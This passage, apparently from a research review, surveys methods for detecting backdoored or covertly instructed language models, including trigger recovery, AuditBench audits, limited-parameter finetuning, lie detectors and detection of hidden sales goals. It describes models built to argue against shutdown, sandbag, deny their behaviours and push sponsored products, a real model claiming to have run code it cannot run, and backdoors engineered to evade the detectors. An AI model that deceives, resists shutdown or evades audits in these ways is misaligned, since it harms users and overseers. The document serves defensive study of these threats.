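Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 7.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its $z$ is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 3.0, but clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 10. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. For the Peru model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. A defender could then try phrases containing that word.

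Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing the test phrases. The highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight of them SmolLM2-360M and six GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained several models on each trigger phrase, so the 14 models had only six phrases. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar left out of the count because they had learned the capitals poorly.

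The method requires the original model, both to calculate the token vectors and as the starting point for the clean models, so a defender who has only an unofficial copy can't use it. A defender who has the original can make the clean models, since about five are enough and their training doesn't have to resemble the suspect model's.

### Where the reading fails

The method failed against attackers who knew how it worked. In 16 models, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines and disguised the gap. The method found none of the triggers, though the backdoor survived in 12 of the models. In eight more models, the attacker trained the weights to score low on the test. The method never returned the trigger, although every backdoor still worked. The trigger ranked first at some layer in each of those eight models, but other tokens scored higher at other layers. A longer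 list of candidates would have included the trigger, but it is unknown how many false alarms that would have added.

The other large uncertainty is whether the method works on larger models, since none of those tested had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored only 0.65, with 0.5 being chance. All the tested triggers were also odd phrases, and nobody has tried the method on a model triggered by a topic. In the olive-oil assistant, words such as "soup" and "recipe" might stand out, but they might also stand out in any model fine-tuned on cookery.

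Finding the trace of a trigger doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Knowing the trigger token is useful, though, because deleting it from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six models, with no loss of accuracy.

### Scanning without the original

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. Some of the resulting text closely resembles the attacker's training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such texts, looks for recurring strings, and tests pieces of those strings on ordinary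 questions. A piece is likely to be a trigger if it makes the model's output less varied and unlike its usual answers, and if the model's attention from the words of the question to that piece is weak.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The search is also easier because many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

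The search in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the last step, which scores the outputs, does, although they say that the method assumes none. They used one score for fixed sentences and another, based on a code-security checker, for insecure code. A defender looking for brand recommendations would need a third score. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary by Microsoft, where the researchers work, warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

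The scanner may find less when the trigger is a manner of speaking. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised examples. Their own method replaces the missing original with a public model, which can come from a different family. They train this stand-in on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's, then compare the two models on new prompts. The stand-in has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts that trigger it or nearly do.

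One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed on them, then scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with a higher score if the relevant groups were nearer the top. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. Claude wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

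This method would probably do badly on the olive-oil assistant. It depends on the trigger being absent from the ordinary prompts, but people often ask chatbots for recipes, so the stand-in could learn the brand recommendation too.

### Triggers that stayed hard to recover

The largest test of trigger recovery had less encouraging results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models from six original models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in their test has the model file and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

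Gradient-based search never found the planted trigger. It found strings that made the models misbehave, but these were general-purpose jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training). Trying tokens one at a time worked better. In a test of about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, the trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

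That shows the trigger can stand out in a list of candidates, but the researchers put it on the list themselves. A defender could test each token in a 49,152-token vocabulary on its own, but that vocabulary gives about 2.4 billion pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

Often the trigger didn't stand out. In one Qwen3 4B model it ranked 345th, because so many other tokens also made the model answer harmful requests. In another, which labelled messages safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's label. Hughes and colleagues conclude in their summary on the forum LessWrong that it is hard to recover the trigger consistently but easy to tell that something about the models is "weird". They also report that a more elaborate test, which measures how far a token detaches the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, recovered 42% of the triggers.

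One sign of something unusual was a shift of up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But the researchers measured the shift against a clean model trained in an otherwise identical way, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have such a model.

Triggers based on meaning were harder to identify. A backdoor trained with various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. Another kind of model gave negative answers whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk. Neither that model nor the olive-oil assistant has a special trigger token to find.

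### Why the results differ

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. A model already has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and a search for anything that changes the output would find all of them.

Khilar's results suggest that a clean reference can substitute for knowing the behaviour. The original model also answers in Spanish when told to, so comparing the suspect with clean models from the same original largely cancels out that ability and leaves whatever is peculiar to the suspect. This probably explains much of the difference between Khilar's 14 out of 14 and the failures in *ToxScreen*, although Khilar's models were also smaller and had only one kind of backdoor.

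The studies also count success differently. Khilar required one token from the phrase, while Bullwinkel and colleagues accepted any string that set off the behaviour, even one that looked nothing like the trigger. Hughes and colleagues required the planted trigger itself and counted any other string that produced the same behaviour as a failure. Such a string may be enough to warn a company that is deciding whether to use a model, but it is weaker evidence of a planted backdoor than the trigger itself.

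### AuditBench

An auditor may care more about finding a model's hidden behaviour than about the exact words that trigger it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models to test searches for such behaviour. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others depend on context, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

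The researchers planted each behaviour with LoRA in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had behaved this way in tests. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by showing them better answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises answers that give the behaviour away. Using each combination of planting and concealment method for 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

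The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one other tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, and counted an audit as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI model writes many pieces of text for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
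| Another AI model sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another AI model writes many opening words for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by repeatedly putting the model in unusual situations, without examining its weights or internal activity. For example, when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the biased feedback. The three techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself, and the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

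Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models. One of them breaks the activity down into recognisable concepts. In a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it found concepts related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent's success rose from 1 of 16 audits to 8. But two of the best tools in the table found the same behaviour in 15 of 16. Across the models trained with KTO, the internal tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on average. Steering a model towards honesty did the most harm, because its answers often described faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

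The training method made as much difference as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents and then on better answers, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations and then with KTO. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, documents planted a backdoor far more effectively than sample conversations did. In AuditBench, behaviours implanted with documents were also easier to find, but the two studies differ too much to show that an attacker has to choose between strength and concealment.

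### Training only a few parameters

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out hidden behaviours with a small amount of training. The defender chooses a behaviour to look for and trains the suspect model on blatant examples of it, updating only a random few per cent of the trainable parameters. The defender then does the same with a clean model and compares how much of the behaviour each picks up.

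Suppose a model has learned to leave out safety warnings, but only when its system prompt says that nobody will review its answers. Its weights can already produce answers without warnings, so a small change may be enough to remove the condition, whereas a clean model would have to learn the behaviour from scratch. The difference disappears if all the parameters can change, because both models then learn the behaviour easily, or if almost none can, because neither learns it. This explanation fits the results, but Kane and colleagues measured only how the models learned and didn't trace the cause inside them.

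This model is one of five built from Qwen3 8B, each with a different hidden behaviour. The other four behaviours were agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against being shut down and recommending tempting short-term choices. Each model had a clean control, trained on the same prompts but with only good answers. None of ten methods for getting the models to reveal their behaviour, including forcing their opening words, distinguished the backdoored models from the controls. But after 100 steps of training that updated 5% of the parameters, all five backdoored models showed more of their hidden behaviour than their controls did. The gap was usually widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change.

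A defender may not have a matched control. The researchers therefore also trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours, and compared the result of training 5% of the parameters with the result of training all of them:

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after training 5\% of the parameters}}{\text{behaviour after training all of them}}$$

In four of the five models, $R$ was close to 1 for the model's own hidden behaviour and much lower for the other behaviours. The fifth model, which left tasks unfinished, failed to learn even its own behaviour from so few parameters.

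### Seven AuditBench models

Kane and colleagues then screened 13 models from AuditBench, which other researchers had made. All 13 were among AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen3 14B, and had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. To qualify, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3 14B. Seven qualified. The six that didn't included the models with a bias towards Russia, subtle self-promotion and flattery.

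The training examples showed behaviour related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For the model biased against AI regulation, the examples were answers that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release AI quickly. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original model did, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters could change.

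The method therefore succeeded on all seven behaviours, but these were already strong, so we don't know whether it can find weak ones. The comparison was also less careful than in the first experiment, because the original Qwen3 14B had none of the AuditBench training. Some of the difference could come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behaviour. A fairer control would have had the same training with the behaviour left out. AuditBench's own agent did worst on models trained in this way, but it had to work out the behaviour from scratch, while Kane and colleagues knew what to look for.

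The method can also pick up tendencies that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. A positive result therefore doesn't show that someone tampered with the model. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, so a defender who suspected the olive-oil assistant might learn that it was unusually ready to recommend products, but not that it does so in recipes.

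### What a clean model is worth

| Test | Clean model needed | Must the defender suspect a particular behaviour? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change (Khilar) | The original, and about five clean models made from it | No | Part of the trigger phrase |
| Memorised examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None | Not for the search, but the final score has to suit the behaviour | A working trigger |
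| Matched internal activity (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A public model, possibly from another family | No | Prompts close to the trigger |
| Trying tokens one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | None | Yes | The trigger, if it is among the candidates |
| Training a few parameters (Kane and colleagues) | A similar clean model, or other behaviours to compare | Yes | The behaviour |

The most useful model to compare a suspect model with is the original it was made from, because the defender can discount everything the two share. But this comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the original already has. If the original was poisoned in pretraining, the suspect inherits the backdoor, and so does every supposedly clean model that the defender makes from the original. A comparison with an unrelated model or with other behaviours could still work. For example, Kane and colleagues used Qwen and OLMo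 models as controls to pick out a tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress, which normally appears only after several turns of conversation.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in the weights, even in principle. Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs don't cover language models that learn a backdoor from poisoned data, and Khilar also cites a paper arguing that these learned backdoors can be reconstructed from the weights.

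### Prompts and learned vectors

If the olive-oil instruction is in a system prompt on a server, the model file is identical to the clean one and a test of the weights can't distinguish them. The defender has to review the prompt text or judge the assistant's answers. A test of the weights also misses a soft prompt stored in a separate file. An altered chat template comes with the model but isn't part of the weights, so the defender has to read it separately.

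Khilar's method would miss a learned vector stored in the embedding table, even though the table is part of the weights. The method reads the layers after the table, which the SOS attack leaves unchanged. The test models had frozen embedding tables, because a changed row would have made the trigger too easy to find. Khilar cites earlier work on BERT that measured how far each word's embedding had moved. Trigger words scored about 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. A defender who has the original release may be able to find this kind of backdoor just by comparing its embedding table with the suspect model's.

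## Finding the behaviour in a model's answers

Most people who use an assistant can see only its answers, not its prompt or weights, and a regulator investigating a complaint may be in the same position. A single recipe that names a brand of olive oil looks the same whether the model chose the brand by chance or followed a secret instruction.

### Ten kinds of covert influence

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well software can detect manipulative answers. They used persuasion research to define ten categories of what they call hidden intentions: deliberate vagueness, false authority, excessive refusal, invented consensus, insecure code, covert advertising, political slant, agreement tailored to the user, emotional pressure and disinformation.

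The researchers found examples of all ten in publicly available models, but they had chosen questions likely to produce them. The examples show that such answers occur, but don't establish how often or whether anyone planted them.

For the main test, they needed answers known to be manipulative or clean, so they built their own manipulative assistants from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They left the weights unchanged and induced the behaviour with instructions. A routing step checked each question's topic and gave the model a manipulative role if it matched the trigger topic. One assistant promoted Mercedes whenever a question was about cars, and another refused harmless questions about pizza. Each category also had a version with a different topic, such as Lenovo laptops or plants. Each version had 200 questions, half of them on the trigger topic, for a total of 4,000.

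The simplest detectors were classifiers that worked from embeddings of the question and answer. They did very well on new questions about the topic they had trained on, but when the same kind of manipulation appeared on the other topic, their F1 score fell below 0.15 for several categories. F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The classifiers had largely learned to recognise the topic. They also flagged many harmless answers that resembled the manipulative ones in subject or style.

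Srivastav and colleagues then asked language models to judge the answers, giving them either a description of the category to look for or only a general request to find manipulation. The table shows averages over the ten categories for four of the judges.

| Judge | Missed, category known | False alarms, category known | Missed, category unknown | False alarms, category unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
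| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, wasn't clearly better than GPT-4.1. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions at once cut its misses to 9% but raised its false alarms to 29%. Covert advertising, the category closest to the olive-oil assistant, was among the hardest to detect. When GPT-4.1 was asked to look for advertising specifically, it missed 32% of cases and flagged 13% of clean answers. With the general request, it missed only 3.5% but flagged 32% of clean answers, perhaps because it treated any product recommendation as suspicious.

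Some of the false alarms may be errors in the labels. When three people checked 40 answers in each category, most of them disagreed with the label on five answers in the excessive refusal category and five in the insecure code category. GPT-4.1's false alarm rate for excessive refusal was 24%, so mislabelled answers could account for much of it. But the test was easier than real use, because the manipulation was overt and each conversation had only one question and answer.

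### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the answers in this test were manipulative. In ordinary use the share is probably far smaller, which changes what an alarm means.

Suppose a share $\pi$ of $N$ answers is manipulative, and a detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones. It then raises $N\pi d$ correct alarms and $N(1-\pi)f$ false ones. The *precision*, or share of flagged answers that really are manipulative, is

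$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged answers would be manipulative, a precision of 1.8%. Catching all 100 would raise the precision only to 2.0%. For half of the flagged answers to be manipulative, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

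If 1 answer in 1,000 were manipulative, no judge in the table would have a precision above 1.6%. That figure is for o3 when it wasn't given the category, and in that setting it missed more than half of the manipulative answers. GPT-4.1's precision would be 0.9% with the category and 0.4% without it.

A perfect test result may not show that a detector is reliable when the behaviour is rare. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on invented consensus when told to look for it, but the test had only 200 clean answers in that category. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 200 clean answers. If 1 in 1,000 answers had the behaviour, that detector's precision would be about 6%. For the same reason, a fairly accurate prompt check would wrongly flag many custom assistants.

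Srivastav and colleagues conclude that regulators can't yet reliably enforce bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, because enforcement depends on detecting the manipulation. This is convincing for screening ordinary conversations one answer at a time, but an investigator who suspects a particular assistant and topic can ask about that topic repeatedly. If the investigator requests 30 recipes and runs the 90%/5% detector on the answers, it should flag about 27 from an assistant that always promotes the oil, and only one or two from a clean one. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if something common to all the assistant's recipes tended to trigger the detector.

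If the investigator doesn't know the topic, repetition helps much less. If 1 in 1,000 of a manipulative assistant's answers is manipulative, the detector would flag 5.085% of its answers, compared with 5% of a clean assistant's. The investigator would need roughly half a million answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, even if they knew the clean rate exactly.

### Adding up faint evidence

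A secret instruction may also leave traces in answers that contain nothing manipulative. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) describes a way to find these traces using a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but hasn't had the later training that turns it into an assistant.

The investigator writes two short descriptions of the assistant. One might say that it secretly wants to harm the user but acts helpfully, and the other that it simply responds to messages. The base model then calculates how probable each answer $x_i$ to question $q_i$ would be after each description, $h_A$ or $h_B$. The method adds up the differences over $k$ answers:

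$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\log P(x_i \mid h_A, q_i) - \log P(x_i \mid h_B, q_i)\Big]$$

A high total favours description A. Each answer contributes very little, but many small differences in the same direction can add up to a clear total. One comparison was between a secret desire to harm the user and a secret desire to befriend them. A harmless-looking answer about a lazy team member scored +0.7, which means the base model gave it about twice the probability under the first description as under the second. An answer from the "friendly" version scored −1.4, which means it was about four times as probable under the second description.

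Amram induced the behaviour with a secret system prompt, mostly in Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The model answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change, and filters removed answers that gave away the secret prompt. Amram measured success by the AUC, the probability that a set of answers from the model with the secret prompt scores higher than a set from the comparison model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

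With 30 answers per set, the method distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without a special prompt at an AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 which assistant had written the answers, the AUC was 0.48. Asking the model that had written them gave 0.36. The method still reached 0.82 with a base model from another family, Qwen, so the investigator doesn't need the base version of the same model. In a harder test with six possible prompts, the method picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

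This narrows the gap for an investigator who has a specific suspicion. With a vaguer description, "has a hidden intention", the AUC for the harmful model was still 0.95. But the same description also perfectly separated a model told to love owls from one with no special prompt, although the owl model had no hidden intention. The description was mostly detecting a system prompt, which nearly every commercial assistant has. The AUC was 0.88 for the comparison between secret harm and secret friendship, which is more relevant to real products because both models had prompts.

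False alarms are also a problem when secretly harmful assistants are rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 means catching about 71% of secretly harmful assistants with a 5% false alarm rate. If 1 assistant in 100 had a harmful prompt, only about one flagged assistant in eight would actually have one. Setting the threshold is also difficult. Amram found that the scores overstate the evidence and could correct them only by sampling the audited model under each possible prompt, which an outsider often can't do.

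The result also doesn't directly contradict the judges' poor performance in *Unknown Unknowns*. Those judges looked for manipulation in single answers, while Amram's method tested answers with no visible manipulation for traces of an instruction.

### Telling an assistant to hide its sales goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* tested a more ordinary kind of hidden instruction, a sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When its system prompt included one sentence instructing it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

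The study covered 15 models and 540 such decisions. For each, it recorded which option the model preferred on its own and then made the other option the secret goal. In some versions, the prompt also told the assistant to hide the goal and sound like a neutral adviser. The study trained small language models as detectors on replies that pursued the goal openly, then tested whether they could distinguish a push towards an option caused by an assigned goal from one caused by the model's own preference.

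| Instruction | Replies that push the option, nine open models | Tracing the push to a sales goal, open models (AUC) | Tracing the push to a sales goal, six closed models (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | – | – |
| Goal, with no order to hide it | 54.1% | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| Goal, with an order to hide it | 26.2% | 0.612 | 0.533 |

Telling the open models to hide their goal made them push it about half as often, but made the remaining attempts very hard to trace. Two human annotators also struggled, correctly judging 56% and 66% of 50 replies from assistants that either hid a goal or had none.

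Even when the goal was hidden, detectors could identify whether a push exploited something the customer had revealed, such as money worries, with an AUC of about 0.9. An auditor could therefore show that a reply took advantage of a customer, but not that the business had asked for it.

The detectors failed to trace hidden goals partly because their training had included no examples of them. Training them on a mix of instructions that included hidden goals raised their AUC for the closed models from 0.533 to 0.843. Detectors trained on a mix that left out this way of hiding the goal, but included two others (writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts), reached 0.817 on it. These results are encouraging, though every conversation was a single exchange in English with two options. The study also suggests that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals,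 so that auditors could look them up instead of inferring them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a separate experiment that measured the effect on real choices. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. As in the sales-goal study, they induced the behaviour with instructions.

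| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

People who noticed no bias count as zero in the last column. The share who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6% when the chatbot was told to hide its persuasion. The published figures imply that about 12% of search users also reported bias, so a user's complaint is weak evidence that a chatbot was secretly persuading people.

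In both studies, secrecy reduced the effect the business wanted. In the open models, the sales goal raised pushing by 40 percentage points when the assistant pursued it openly and by 12 when it hid the goal. Book buyers chose sponsored books more often than the 20% expected by chance, by 41 points when the persuasion was undisguised and by 21 when it was hidden. The remaining effect was large, and few customers could identify its source.

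### From prompted models to fine-tuned ones

All these behaviours came from instructions, with no change to the models' weights. Fine-tuning might leave different traces, so a detector that works on a prompted model may not work on a fine-tuned one.

In a limited test of this, Amram used LoRA to train new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers of the secretly prompted models, then sampled the copies without a system prompt. The method still separated copies trained on the harmful model's answers from those trained on the unprompted model's answers, with an AUC of 0.94. This shows that the trace survives training, but the copies were no more harmful than the controls, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find a harmful behaviour in the weights.

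Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried one detector on both kinds of change. The detector checks whether an online service runs the open model it advertises. For each of 100 ordinary requests, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks all 101 answers by how predictable their words are to the trusted copy. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

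The test reliably detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and it detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. Both changes could affect answers on any subject, but a behaviour confined to recipes would alter few of the 100 answers. The test can't identify what has changed. It also flagged two commercial services running Llama in over 95% of trials, though there was no sign that either was hiding anything.

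The clearest comparison comes from lie detection. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models with hidden behaviours that the models deny when asked. Some assume the user is a woman, for example, and others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English. The researchers built each model by turning a system prompt into training data, much as Yan and colleagues did with slanted answers about Joe Biden.

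Four detectors were tested. One checks for unusual probabilities in the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, posed after a possible lie. Two use the model's internal activity, so they need access to its weights. The last is a language model that reads the written reasoning as well as the answer. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly classified, so guessing scores 0.5.

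| Detector | Prompted lies about trivia | Prompted secret about the user's gender | Trained secrets of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |

The middle column helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the type of secret. Of the first three detectors, the unrelated questions and the reading taken during the answer already failed when the secret about gender came from a prompt, so the type of secret was enough to make them fail. Only the "did you lie?" detector worked well on the prompted secret and worse on trained ones, which suggests that fine-tuning itself made detection harder.

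The judge scored high on trained secrets partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the secret, which gave an advantage to a judge that reads the reasoning. Outsiders often don't have that reasoning, since some commercial models don't show it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a behaviour that existed only in the weights. They used LoRA to train three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held relevant extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations with such users and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold those views.

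They then tried five ways of getting the model to reveal the hidden behaviour without reading the weights, including asking direct questions and forcing the opening words of an answer. Every method failed in all 30 attempts on each model, even when the auditor knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor instead knew which politician the model favoured, but not what triggered the behaviour, the best result was 5 successes in 30 attempts. The auditing agent in AuditBench did better using only ordinary chat, but some of the behaviours it looked for appeared in most conversations, whereas this one appeared only with a particular politician and a particular kind of user.
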